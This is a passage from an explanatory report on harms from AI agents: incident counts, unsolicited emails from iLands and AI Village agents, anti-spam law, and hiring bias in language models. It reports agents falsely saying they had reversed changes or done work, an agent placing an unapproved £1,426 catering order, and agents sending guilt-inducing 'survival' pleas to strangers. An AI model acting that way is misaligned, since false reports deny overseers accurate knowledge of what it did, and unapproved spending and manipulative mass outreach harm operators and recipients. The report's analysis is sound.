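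The 60 per cent is the share of reported failures that caused severe damage, not the share of all tasks or even of all failed tasks. Someone who loses weeks of work is more likely to file a report than someone who gets a clumsy piece of code. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, so the 547 incidents could have come from a hundred thousand tasks or a hundred million. Al Hasan and Biswas make this point and decline to estimate the probability of failure per task. Companies also fix many failures privately, which keeps them out of public reports.

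The grades do not measure harm per action either. The $2,400 cloud bill built up over six months and the code was deleted in one working session, yet both are examples of critical harm on the study's scale. An early grade can also be wrong, as with PocketOS's loss, which looked irreversible for more than a day.

The study includes 86 incidents in which an agent claimed without evidence to have done something or looked into it. In one, a developer had told an agent to add new code without changing any existing code, but the agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, the agent reported that it had reversed the change, but it hadn't. An operator who relies on an agent's own reports may take longer to notice a problem, or may believe the harm has stopped while it continues.

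### When the estimate misleads

The estimate counts actions, so it gives the total harm only if each action does about the same amount. If the 288,000 unwanted messages go to 288,000 people and each person spends five seconds deleting one, the company has wasted 400 hours of other people's time, but nobody has suffered much. The same messages could instead go to 1,000 people in a single afternoon, 288 each. Their inboxes might then become unusable, and somebody might miss a message from a hospital. In that case, the later messages would do more harm than the first few.

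Harm per action can instead fall with repetition. If the recipients' mail programs moved everything after the twentieth message to a junk folder, only 20,000 of the 288,000 messages would reach an inbox. A second copy of an invoice may confuse the recipient, but few people will read the fiftieth. Some repeated actions do no further harm, such as cancelling a booking the agent has already cancelled.

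Knight's trades are a real case in which the harm per action changed, because they were large enough to move prices. According to the SEC, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume in 37 stocks while the price moved by more than ten per cent. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and some got better ones, so the number of executions is a poor measure of how much any particular trader lost or gained.

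The rate and the harmful share can also change during the exposure window, particularly when people try to intervene. If they do, the operator should estimate the harm in each period separately and add the results. Suppose the sales company's technician tries a repair after three hours, and it makes every message unwanted instead of half of them. The agents send 216,000 unwanted messages in the first three hours and 144,000 in the last one, a total of 360,000. The failed repair adds 72,000 unwanted messages, as many as another hour of the original fault would have.

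## Unsolicited messages sent by AI agents

In the sales company example, the 288,000 unwanted messages came from a misread column in a customer list. Most of the agents that annoyed real recipients in 2025 and 2026 made no such error. Nobody told them to send spam, and many of their messages were polite and individually written, but some people received dozens in a week. Criminal spam is a separate problem because the software does what its operator wants. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025) reports that AI generates over 51 per cent of all spam emails.

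### How an agent arrives at spam

Suppose an owner tells an agent to earn $20 and gives it web access and an email account. The agent has no customers, so it has to find some. Emailing people who might want its services is a reasonable next step, and a human freelancer might do the same. If nobody answers, the task is still unfinished, so the agent writes to someone else, and it can end up sending bulk email without being told to.

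*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email that the security writer Bruce Schneier received from an AI agent. According to the email, the agent had a server, a wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to raise the balance to $10. It listed three rules: not to borrow its operator's identity, not to forge documents or defeat identity checks, and never to claim to be human. None of these rules limited how many strangers it could email.

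Jay points out in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* that a personalised email used to take a person a few minutes of research, which limited how many anyone could send. An agent can do the research for every recipient. Suppose an agent seeking freelance work spends five cents on computing for each email and charges $20 for a job. One sale then pays for 400 emails. If each recipient spends 30 seconds on the message, those emails take up more than three hours of other people's time, which doesn't count against the agent's budget. One agent sent the writer of the blog AI Weirdness six emails within a minute.

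An agent usually can't see what other instances have sent. A hundred agents can each correctly conclude that one polite email to a professor is acceptable, and the professor then gets a hundred emails. In a sales office, somebody would probably notice that the whole team was writing to the same person.

Even an agent that knows about the other messages may handle them badly. A reporter at Semafor received a pitch for a networking event from Gaskell, one of seven agents that a student in Manchester was using to organise the event. The reporter asked and learned that Gaskell had offered the same "exclusive" to other journalists. Another agent on the team had already lost its email access after placing a £1,426 catering order without approval.

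### The iLands emails of 2026

The best-documented case involves iLands, a US-based platform where people create AI characters that can work, trade and socialise. It launched publicly on 27 July 2026, according to the Indian newspaper Mint (2026), which summarised a 25 September report in the journal Nature. Another summary, newmoney's *Όταν η AI γίνεται επιχειρηματίας*, explains that users need no programming skills. They choose a name, picture, goals and personality for the agent, which runs on a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

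The agents pay for their use of these models with tokens. Every action uses some up, and an agent that runs out goes dormant, according to Inc. Russia. Its owner can buy more, or the agent can try to earn them by selling services. Kaixin Tang, the founder, told Nature that people had bought about 80 per cent of the tokens so far, so humans were still funding most of the agents' running costs.

Many of the agents looked for income by email. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), an article for the news site Futurism, quotes a pitch from an agent called Yun that had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. Yun's profile picture appeared to show a preteen child. The agent's listing on the platform had attracted no orders in 26 days, and its email described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". Such language can put pressure on the reader, but it is poor evidence that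 an agent fears anything, since a model can easily produce a matching plea when its input includes a shrinking budget.

*AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists a range of offers from AI agents, including a $20 fact check, descriptions of surveillance footage and a paid explanation of what an AI agent is. The AI researcher Toby Walsh was amused by an email offering him his portrait for $20, which the agent claimed would help it "survive". Adrian Barnett, a statistician in Australia, received a more serious request for data on research papers that might be fraudulent. The agent disclosed that it was an AI and promised not to share the data, but Barnett refused because he could not tell where sensitive information would end up.

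Futurism received more than a dozen of these emails in six weeks. Journalist Ernie Smith received more than a dozen in three days, several of which offered to do the kind of research he does for a living (*The Worst Spam Emails*, Tedium, 2026).

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness and ethics, received even more emails. He first reported at least 30 over several days, some within half an hour of each other, then told Koebler he had received about 40 in the week since he first noticed them on 9 September. Nature later gave his count as more than 50 in one week. These counts are rough and may cover different periods, so they do not show how fast the number of emails was growing. Most of the emails asked for donations or payment for work. Sebo did not reply, partly because there were so many.

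The founders told Nature that iLands had about 70,000 active agents. Its public counter showed more than 81,000 on 25 September, and the platform's home page, *The User-Generated Agent Network*, gave 77,508 on 23 October. The counter includes agents in a "low power mode". None of these figures shows how many agents were sending email.

Tang apologised to Sebo on X. "Our review found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails," he wrote, adding that the burden on recipients was just as real. He announced an unsubscribe option and said that iLands was still reviewing rate limits, a way to make agents stop contacting someone, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably keep several agents from approaching the same person. Koebler confirmed that the emails now had an unsubscribe link. Recipients could use it to block an email's sender or everything from iLands,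 but only after receiving at least one unwanted message.

Lijin Chen, a co-founder of iLands, told Nature that the company had anti-spam filters in addition to the safeguards in the underlying models. The company acknowledged that it could not guarantee its agents would never behave maliciously. Filters that judge each message separately would have trouble catching many of these emails, which would have been harmless if their recipients had received only one.

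### Why so many agents wrote to the same people

No agent had to send many emails for Sebo to receive 50 in a week. If 70,000 agents were active and each email came from a different one, only one agent in 1,400 wrote to him, and a limit of one email per agent to any given person would not have stopped any of the messages.

The number of emails a person can expect is the total that all agents send, multiplied by the share addressed to that person. If 70,000 agents each send one email a week to somebody picked at random from a million people, the average person receives 0.07 emails a week, or about one every 14 weeks. To receive 50 a week, a person would have to be picked about 700 times as often as the average. If only a tenth of the agents sent their weekly email, one in every 140 emails would have to go to that person to reach 50.

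Sebo's research probably made him a likely target. Nearly all the emails he received began by mentioning his work on AI consciousness, agency or welfare. An agent looking for somebody who might pay an AI or take its questions seriously can draw on its model's training and on web searches, which both tend to produce the same few names. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are now emailing researchers on their own* quotes an agent's email: "I'm writing because your work addresses questions I actually face". Agents on iLands also wrote to the philosophers Henry Shevlin and Toby Ord, and to Cameron Berg, an AI alignment researcher.

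Schneier suspects that training data explains the emails he gets. People have long written to him with odd security problems, and a model trained on the internet may have learned that he is the person to ask. Janelle Shane, who writes AI Weirdness, thinks she gets AI-related emails simply because her name comes up in searches for "AI writers".

Agents can choose the same target without sharing a platform. Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford University, wrote an agent in 306 lines of code and gave it persistent memory, web access and a limited credit balance. He gave it no sales target or list of names, and told it to decide for itself what it wanted to do. According to Fast Company Middle East, the agent noted the limits on its resources, turned to philosophy papers and emailed researchers, including Shevlin.

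Jay had a similar experience after a much more obscure trigger, a mention of his database software on 18 August in a discussion on the forum Hacker News that had more than a thousand comments. Two agents, one from iLands and one from a company called Organ, found the comment, worked out his email address and wrote to him on the same day. The first offered research on his competitors for $20 and promised "no follow-up spam". Keeping that promise would not reduce the number of first emails that other agents send.

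Publicizing an unsolicited message can attract more of them. After Shevlin posted about the email from Yue's agent, other agents saw the post and wrote to him with follow-up questions. Agents on iLands can also exchange notes, so they could share the names of people who have paid or replied, although nobody has shown that Sebo's name spread this way.

All these accounts come from people who received enough strange email to write about it. They show that many agents can contact the same person, but not how often this happens or how many people it affects. This problem differs from the correlated errors in the earlier calculation because each message may be nearly harmless, and the damage comes from many agents choosing the same person. Only someone who can count messages across agents, such as the platform or a mail provider, can enforce a limit per recipient.

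### The AI Village thank-you emails

An agent can also send spam even when no money is at stake. AI Village is a public experiment by AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage. It began in April 2025 with four agents that had a computer, a group chat and the goal of raising as much money for charity as they could. In December the goal was "Do random acts of kindness!"

The agents had email through a Google Workspace account and used it to send unsolicited messages of appreciation to programmers and teachers. *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, an emailexpert article for people who work with bulk email, reports that nobody had prompted the agents to use email for this.

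Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received one of the messages on Christmas Day. It was a thank-you note for his contributions to computing and, as Willison notes, was credited to "Claude Opus 4.5 AI Village". Pike's furious response on the social network Bluesky spread widely. Willison sympathised because he thinks a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful.

The agents found Pike's email address through a feature of GitHub, a code-sharing site, that displays a change to a program as plain text, often with its author's email address. They made several attempts to draft the email. They also followed a procedure they called "Law M", which they had devised because agents sometimes reported sending emails that had never gone out. It required them to look for the "Message sent" notice, check that the Sent folder had grown by one, and verify the time and recipient.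 It did not require them to consider whether Pike would want the email.

After the complaints, the agents began writing documentation about consent. The AI Village team changed the agents' prompt to tell them not to send unsolicited emails, and emailexpert confirmed the change by looking at their later activity. On iLands, tens of thousands of agents have goals that their owners chose, so a similar correction would have to come through something the agents share, such as the platform's rules or its email system.

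### Whether the agents overstepped

The thank-you emails fit the definition of a misaligned action fairly well. The organisers asked for kindness, Pike found the result intrusive, and the organisers then prohibited such messages. The goal was also badly specified. A person who hears "random acts of kindness" will usually understand that the recipient should enjoy them, but the prompt did not include this, and the agents had no check for it.

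The iLands emails are harder to classify. Tang says the agents made these choices themselves. When Berg complained about a manipulative pitch, Tang replied, "Neither iLands nor any human specified whom this message should target". Chen told Nature that the company had not foreseen agents looking for research collaborations. An agent called Wren gave a similar account when the science writer John Horgan asked whom it worked for. It said that a human had "awakened" it but did not direct its work or take any of the money (Horgan, 2026, *Ass-Kissing AI Agents Are Disrupting My Life*). Horgan had no way to check Wren's account.

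Critics put more of the responsibility on the platform. Koebler describes earning money from gig work as the entire purpose of iLands, and Smith calls it a version of the freelance marketplace Fiverr for autonomous bots. The company created the token budget and lets agents earn their way out of dormancy. It also celebrates cold emails that succeed. On 23 October, more than a month after Tang's apology, the home page featured an agent called Pip, whose "one careful email" to Shevlin had led to a paid commission. It also featured Zack Addy, which wrote to Ord and became the first agent in the company's records with verified dollar earnings. Another agent had earned $25 through a programme called "First Paycheck".

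The critics could be right even if Tang's statement is true, because an incentive can lead to emails without a directive. Yue's agent wrote to researchers with even less encouragement. Tang's statement also relies on the company's own review and addresses only whether there was an order to send the emails. Recipients wanted to know why the emails kept coming, which the lack of an order doesn't explain.

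The incentive did not force agents to write to strangers, though. Rob, an AI songwriter featured on the same home page, set up a public storefront and offers a free first verse instead of sending cold emails. Most agents evidently never wrote to Sebo. Some of the blame may therefore lie with how particular agents pursued their goals. Berg complained about a pitch that went beyond an ordinary offer of work by trying to make him feel guilty.

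A single polite iLands pitch looks close to what the platform encouraged, so it is hard to say that it went against the operator's wishes. But nobody seems to have intended for one person to receive fifty pitches in a week, and those pitches broke a norm that the founder accepts. Tang reportedly wrote that "Agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox." The source for this quotation, *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source* (favour_ilands, 2026), was written by an iLands agent, but the quotation agrees with his apology to Sebo. If the incentive is a large part of the cause, stricter instructions will help less than they did at AI Village, because agents will still run out of tokens and need somebody to pay for more.

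Some mass mailings are probably intentional. In *Laying it on thick* (2026), the novelist Robin Sloan describes a sharp rise in flattering emails that connect some new project to his work. He infers that the senders told an AI system to find 500 people and write to each one. If he is right, the agents did as they were told, and the senders used them to spam.

### How the email industry defines spam

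Organisations that fight spam do not all define it the same way. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources that mail providers use for blocking, counts any unsolicited bulk email as spam, which emailexpert summarises as substantially similar messages sent at scale without verifiable permission. November 2025 guidance from M3AAWG, an industry group that works against online abuse, focuses on deceptive practices that make bulk mail look like personal correspondence, such as using many accounts to get around sending limits.

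emailexpert considers the AI Village emails spam by the first definition and probably also a violation of M3AAWG's guidance. Part of its argument is that Law M was "simulated engagement". This is unconvincing, because the procedure let the agents confirm that they had sent a message and did not imitate a reader opening or answering it.

Whether the iLands emails count as bulk mail depends on whether one counts messages by agent or across the whole platform. An agent that writes one original email to Sebo has not sent bulk mail, but the platform's agents together sent him dozens of messages with much the same purpose, from addresses that shared the platform's domain. A definition based only on individual senders would miss the combined volume that made these emails a nuisance.

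### What the law requires

The main US federal law on unsolicited commercial email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, allows such email under certain conditions. The sender must not use false header information or a misleading subject line, and must identify the message as an advertisement. The email must include a valid postal address and a clear way to opt out of further messages, and the sender must honour an opt-out within ten business days. The Act applies to a single email as well as to a mass mailing.

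Wren's first pitch to Horgan offered a short research brief for $30. The email, as Horgan reproduces it, identifies its author as an AI agent but includes no postal address or opt-out, although he may have left out a footer. Tang had to add an unsubscribe option, which suggests that earlier emails lacked one. Commercial pitches without a clear opt-out would probably have violated the Act.

It is less clear who would be liable. The Act defines the sender as the person who initiates a message and whose product, service or website the message promotes. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the obvious candidates are its owner and PawLogic, the company behind iLands. When Horgan asked Wren who would get the $30, Wren answered that the money would come to it and pay for its computing. But an agent can't legally own money, so a court would have to look at who controlled the payment and who benefited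 from it.

PawLogic might argue that it only transmitted other people's messages. The Act exempts "routine conveyance", the automatic transmission of a message for which another person has identified the recipients or provided their addresses. Tang's defence could weaken this argument. If no human chose whom to contact, no other person identified the recipients, and the exemption may not apply. The Act does not mention AI agents, so this is an interpretation of its wording, not a settled rule.

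Who counts as the sender also affects what an opt-out covers. If each owner is a separate sender, Sebo might have to opt out dozens of times, whereas one opt-out should cover all of the platform's agents if the platform is the sender.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the Act along with other authorities, set the maximum civil penalty at $53,088 per email in January 2025. In theory, 50 unlawful emails to one person could therefore bring a penalty of about $2.65 million, though a court can impose much less. State attorneys general and internet access providers can also sue under the Act, but ordinary recipients can't.

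In the European Union, by contrast, a business generally needs a person's consent before it sends them direct marketing by email, under the ePrivacy Directive of 2002. It may email existing customers about similar products without this consent if it gives them an easy way to refuse. The sender may not conceal on whose behalf it is writing. Member states decide how far to protect companies and other organisations, so the rules for work addresses vary between countries.

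Each member state sets its own penalties under the directive. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies when someone collects and uses a person's email address, and it gives people an absolute right to object to direct marketing. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Responsibility under the GDPR falls mainly on the "controller", the party that decides why and how to use the data. An owner who sets an agent's goals and a platform that supplies its email system could both be controllers, depending on how much each decides.

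Neither system covers every kind of message that agents have sent:

| Message | US CAN-SPAM Act | EU direct marketing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Offer of paid work, such as a $30 research brief | Covered | Covered |
| Request for a donation | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |
| Question about the recipient's research | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Thank-you note | Not covered | Probably not covered |

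The US Act applies to messages whose primary purpose is to promote a commercial product or service. An agent that offers to write or research something for a fee is promoting a service, even if it presents the offer as a search for work. A plain request for a donation does not promote a product or service. In Europe, a working party of data protection authorities concluded in 2004 that direct marketing includes fundraising by charities. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to an agent that asks for money to buy tokens, even though the agent is not a charity.

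The email to Pike advertised nothing, so it probably fell outside both sets of marketing rules. Where the GDPR applies, an organisation would still need a legal basis for taking someone's address from a code repository and sending them a thank-you note.

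## Discrimination by one system deciding many cases

People who got dozens of emails from iLands agents could count them and complain. But an unfair rejection looks like any other, so discrimination becomes apparent only when somebody compares outcomes across groups. Most research that makes this comparison studies screening tools or language models that answer one question at a time, so its findings can only suggest what an agent might do.

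### How a small tilt adds up

Suppose an employer's agent scores applicants out of 100 and passes on everyone with 60 or more. It has learned to score applicants two points lower if they are over 45. An older applicant who deserves 80 gets 78 and still goes through, while one who deserves 40 would have failed anyway. The bias changes the outcome only for those who deserve 60 or 61. They are all borderline, so a manager who opens one of their files will find some weakness that seems to justify the rejection. If 4 per cent of older applicants deserve one of those two scores, the agent wrongly rejects 4,000 of every 100,000 older applicants.

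A bias can change many outcomes even when it explains very little of the variation in a system's decisions. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose which of two candidates to interview. On average, the match between a candidate's background and the vacancy explained 16.5 per cent of the variation in the models' choices, while race, gender and age together explained only 1.6 per cent. Yet the model with the strongest age bias was 12.7 percentage points less likely to pick a candidate over 45 than one under 35.

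The reasons a model gives don't help much in detecting discrimination either. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models write a short justification before each hiring decision. The justifications sounded neutral even when the decisions as a whole favoured one group.

Chance also produces differences between groups, but it matters less as the number of cases grows. If a fair system selects half of 100,000 applicants on average, chance will usually move the total by no more than about 300 either way. A constant bias of one percentage point moves it by 1,000, always in the same direction.

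### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who receive the favourable decision. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule in US employment guidance, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

Suppose an agent screens 100,000 applicants from each of two groups and selects 50 per cent of the first and 40 per cent of the second. The impact ratio is 40/50, or 0.8. The four-fifths rule flags only ratios below 0.8, so it does not flag this one, although the agent selected 10,000 fewer applicants from the second group than it would have at the first group's rate.

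A low ratio can also be a matter of luck, so investigators usually add a test of statistical significance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the system treated the groups alike, chance would produce a z of 1.96 or more in either direction about one time in 20. With selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent, z is about 1 for 50 applicants in each group, which could easily be due to chance, and about 45 for 100,000 in each group.

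The ratio depends heavily on how selective the decision is. If an agent approves 95 per cent of one group and 77 per cent of another, the ratio is 0.81 and raises no warning, even though the second group is refused more than four times as often. If it approves 2 per cent and 1.5 per cent of the two groups, the ratio is 0.75, but the gap is only 500 approvals per 100,000 people. An operator needs to check both the ratio and the number of people affected.

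### The pymetrics records

The largest set of real decisions comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses its records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from random profiles in its database. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers were unlikely to consider the others further.

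| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Every pooled ratio passes the four-fifths test, as pymetrics's own researchers had reported. But the US guidelines apply to each job separately, so Bommasani and colleagues repeated the analysis for each position. They counted adverse impact where a group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant.

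Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 17.6 per cent met both conditions. Testing hundreds of positions inevitably produces some false alarms, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 per cent. After the correction, 82 positions (10.6 per cent) remained flagged.

Those 82 positions drew 39,986 applications from Black applicants, about a quarter of all the applications that Black applicants made. If the models had recommended these applications at the rate of the most selected group for each position, they would have recommended another 11,513. The average gap in these positions was about 29 percentage points, compared with less than 6 in the pooled data. For Asian applicants, the same calculation gives another 29,320 recommendations out of 115,317 applications. This method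 overstates the gaps a little, because the top group is sometimes ahead only by chance.

Pooling hides gaps like these by diluting them. Suppose White applicants have a selection rate of 58 per cent for every job. A quarter of Black applicants apply for jobs where their rate is 30 per cent, and the rest apply for jobs where it is also 58 per cent. The pooled rate for Black applicants is then 51 per cent. The ratio of Black to White selection rates is 0.52 in the first set of jobs but 0.88 in the pooled data. Opposite gaps can also cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose totals could still look balanced. They warn that New York City's guidance on auditing hiring algorithms appears to merge data from different employers in this way.

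The company had tried to prevent such results. It aimed to remove bias from every model before use, and outside researchers it funded found this constraint built into the training of the seven models they inspected. The games also did not ask about race. A model can evidently pass its developer's checks and still produce a large gap among actual applicants.

These records have serious limits as evidence about agents. The pymetrics models scored games that applicants played, took no actions and predate most current AI agents. Race was missing for about 60 per cent of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues expect this to make their count of affected people too low. Applicants who state their race may also differ from those who don't, so the ratios could be too high or too low. The researchers also had no independent measure of who would have done the jobs well.

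In the United States, adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. Its legal weight is uncertain because a 2025 executive order called for scrutiny of liability based on unequal outcomes.

### Names, ages and proxies

A language model can associate a name with race or gender, and a graduation year with age, because its training text contains those associations. Researchers measure the effect by giving a model the same application under different names.

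Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen models on 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles written to fit real US job adverts. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to whether a candidate should get a callback. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" for White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than for Black-sounding ones. The thirteen later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only old model tested, so the contrast between generations may reflect that model more than its period.

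GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 94 per cent of the pairs, so someone who checked a few by hand would probably not have noticed any bias. Yet among 100,000 Black applicants, that bias would mean 2,120 fewer callbacks. The four-fifths rule would usually miss it too. If White applicants had a callback rate of 50 per cent, the impact ratio would be 0.96, well above the rule's threshold of 0.8.

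Tests as simple as this one may not predict how a model behaves in a real company. Karvonen and Marks started with simple hiring prompts that warned against bias, and found hardly any. They then added details a real employer would supply, such as its name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates, even though the prompts still warned against bias. If an operator tests an agent before adding the company's own material, the test may therefore miss bias that appears once the agent is deployed.

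All ten models in the study by Bone and colleagues were less likely to choose the older candidate, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points. The researchers also compared each finished model with its base version, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. This training made older candidates 3.6 points less likely to get a callback on average. In IBM's Granite 4, the age gap grew from nothing to 10 points. The same training made the models better at matching candidates' skills to jobs, so a developer cannot simply leave it out.

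The direction of bias can also depend on the wording of a job advert. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that higher scores for women are widespread among current models, but cites a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations reflected the gendered language of adverts in male-dominated fields. Some apparent bias may be a more general instability in how models judge applicants. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank applicants can react as strongly to résumé changes unrelated to demographics as to changes that signal race or gender.

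Removing names doesn't solve the problem, because other details can act as proxies for them. Suppose an agent marks down anyone who has spent a year or more out of work. This affects people who have been ill and parents, mostly mothers, who stayed at home with a child. Each rejection is based on a true fact about the applicant. The gap may matter for jobs where skills go out of date quickly, so an employer would have to check whether it predicts performance.

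Karvonen and Marks tested another proxy by removing the names from résumés and adding a line about membership of a college alumni network. Some résumés mentioned Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory. That line was enough to bias the models' decisions. A college also signals prestige and region, but the bias shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason.

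### Whom an agent contacts and what it offers

A recruiting agent may decide whom to approach before anyone has applied. People it never contacts receive no rejection and do not appear in the selection rate, which counts only applicants. The same is true of people it never finds because it searches one professional network and not another.

In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied whom recruiters contact at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Its recruiters search a database of CVs and contact about 23 people per job. Since 2023, software has also suggested 100 candidates for each job, which recruiters can use or ignore. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters looked at the suggestions, they contacted women at 0.854 times the rate of men, measured across all available CVs. If Jobindex had automatically contacted the software's top suggestions for the same jobs instead,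 the figure would have been 0.710.

Recruiters could not see names, photographs or gender during the study. Kaya and Bogers think the software may have learned its bias from earlier years, when names and photographs were visible. Part of the gap could also come from the mix of jobs that employers advertised, since the ratio covers all available CVs, including those of people in other fields. The software is not an agent and only makes suggestions, but an agent with the same rankings and an email account would send the invitations itself.

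From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to score childcare benefit applications for risk of error or fraud, and one risk factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials examined the highest-scoring applications without knowing why they had scored high. The authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small mistakes, and demanded full repayment. The Dutch data protection regulator found in 2020 that this use of nationality was discriminatory, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. Harsh benefit rules and officials' own decisions also caused much of the harm.

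Agents' everyday choices can also differ by group. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 agents fictional personas and had them choose between two reasonable actions, such as booking a childcare place through an online portal or texting the provider. When the choice was between a formal and an informal route like this, Native American and Pacific Islander personas took the formal one 39.9 per cent of the time, against 57.4 per cent for White, Black and Asian personas. An agent that made the same assumption about its user might leave that person without a written record of a booking.

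The atlas contains 506 such differences, in activities from shopping to dealing with government offices. The researchers searched for them and rewrote scenarios that showed none, so the number does not measure how common they are. The agents were also playing a character, which is not quite the same as acting for a real person.

In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models what salary a job candidate should seek, changing only the name and pronouns. All four recommended more for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. The models also gave remote work and parental leave a higher priority for women, and company shares a higher priority for men. A user can ignore this advice, but an agent that conducted the negotiation might open with the lower figure, and the user would never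 see the figure it would have chosen under a man's name. If even the smallest gap carried through to pay, it would cost 10,000 women about $16 million a year.

Gao and colleagues also ran callback tests on three of these models, and the results differed from those for salary advice. Llama 3.3 70B favoured women for callbacks but recommended that they ask for less money. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant gender gap in callbacks but did show one in salary advice. A model can therefore pass a fairness test in one task and fail in another. An operator whose agent both screens candidates and negotiates their pay has to test each task separately.

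A company whose agent negotiates in each customer's language could treat national groups differently without recording anyone's nationality. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) reports that changing the language of a negotiation between models changed the outcome even when the rules and incentives stayed the same. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026), models bargaining over items such as cars, phones and housing reached a deal in 52.5 per cent of negotiations in English and 77.3 per cent in Korean. It is less clear which group would benefit, since an agent can reach more deals by giving too much away.

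### Human decisions as a comparison

The alternative to an automated decision is usually a human one, and human decisions are often biased. Bertrand and Mullainathan, whose experiment Gao and colleagues took as a model, sent fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. They reported in 2004 that White-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than Black-sounding names, an impact ratio of about 0.67. Kline, Rose and Walters later sent some 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 percentage points within employers. Most of the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested had smaller racial gaps than that, but in favour of Black applicants. This is still unequal treatment, and a small average gap does not help people who apply for one of the jobs where the gap is large.

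Automated systems are also much easier to test than human recruiters. Gao and colleagues could give each model tens of thousands of matched profiles that differed only in the name. A recruiter shown the same CV twice can't be expected to judge it independently the second time. An office that relies on human recruiters may not know that they discriminate, because they keep few records of why they rejected people.

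Once someone finds a bias in a model, they may be able to remove it from every future decision at once. Karvonen and Marks found internal model patterns that differed between Black and White candidates or between men and women, and set them to a neutral midpoint. This reduced the gaps between groups to below 2.5 per cent in every test and usually below 1 per cent, with little loss of general ability. Training courses for recruiters do not work as reliably. However, the method requires access to a model's internals, which a company renting a commercial model does not normally have.

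These advantages only help if somebody uses them. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), in its catalogue of business agents, describes an interviewing agent that "conducts consistent, unbiased initial interviews at scale". But consistency isn't evidence of fairness, since a system can apply the same bias to everyone. The pymetrics models were consistent enough for researchers to rerun them on old applicants, yet nobody reported their gaps until outsiders split the data by position.

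Agents are also harder to test than models that only answer "yes" or "no". At its most predictable setting, such a model gives nearly the same result each time, while an agent can choose different sources and take different steps from one run to the next. A fair test of an agent therefore requires many runs of the whole job, including its searches and messages.

The results from Jobindex suggest that employers can use people and software together. Recruiters who looked at the software's suggestions and then searched for themselves contacted women at 0.854 times the rate for men, compared with 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the suggestions. However, recruiters chose when to use the software, so the jobs may have differed in other ways. The evidence is clearer that recruiters improved on the software's own selection for the same jobs.

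Bone and colleagues point out that the discrimination Kline, Rose and Walters measured varied greatly from one company to another. This variation also limits the harm of human bias, because someone whom a prejudiced recruiter turns down may get a fair hearing at the next company. A fair hearing becomes less likely if both companies screen applicants with the same model.

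## The same applicants rejected by many employers

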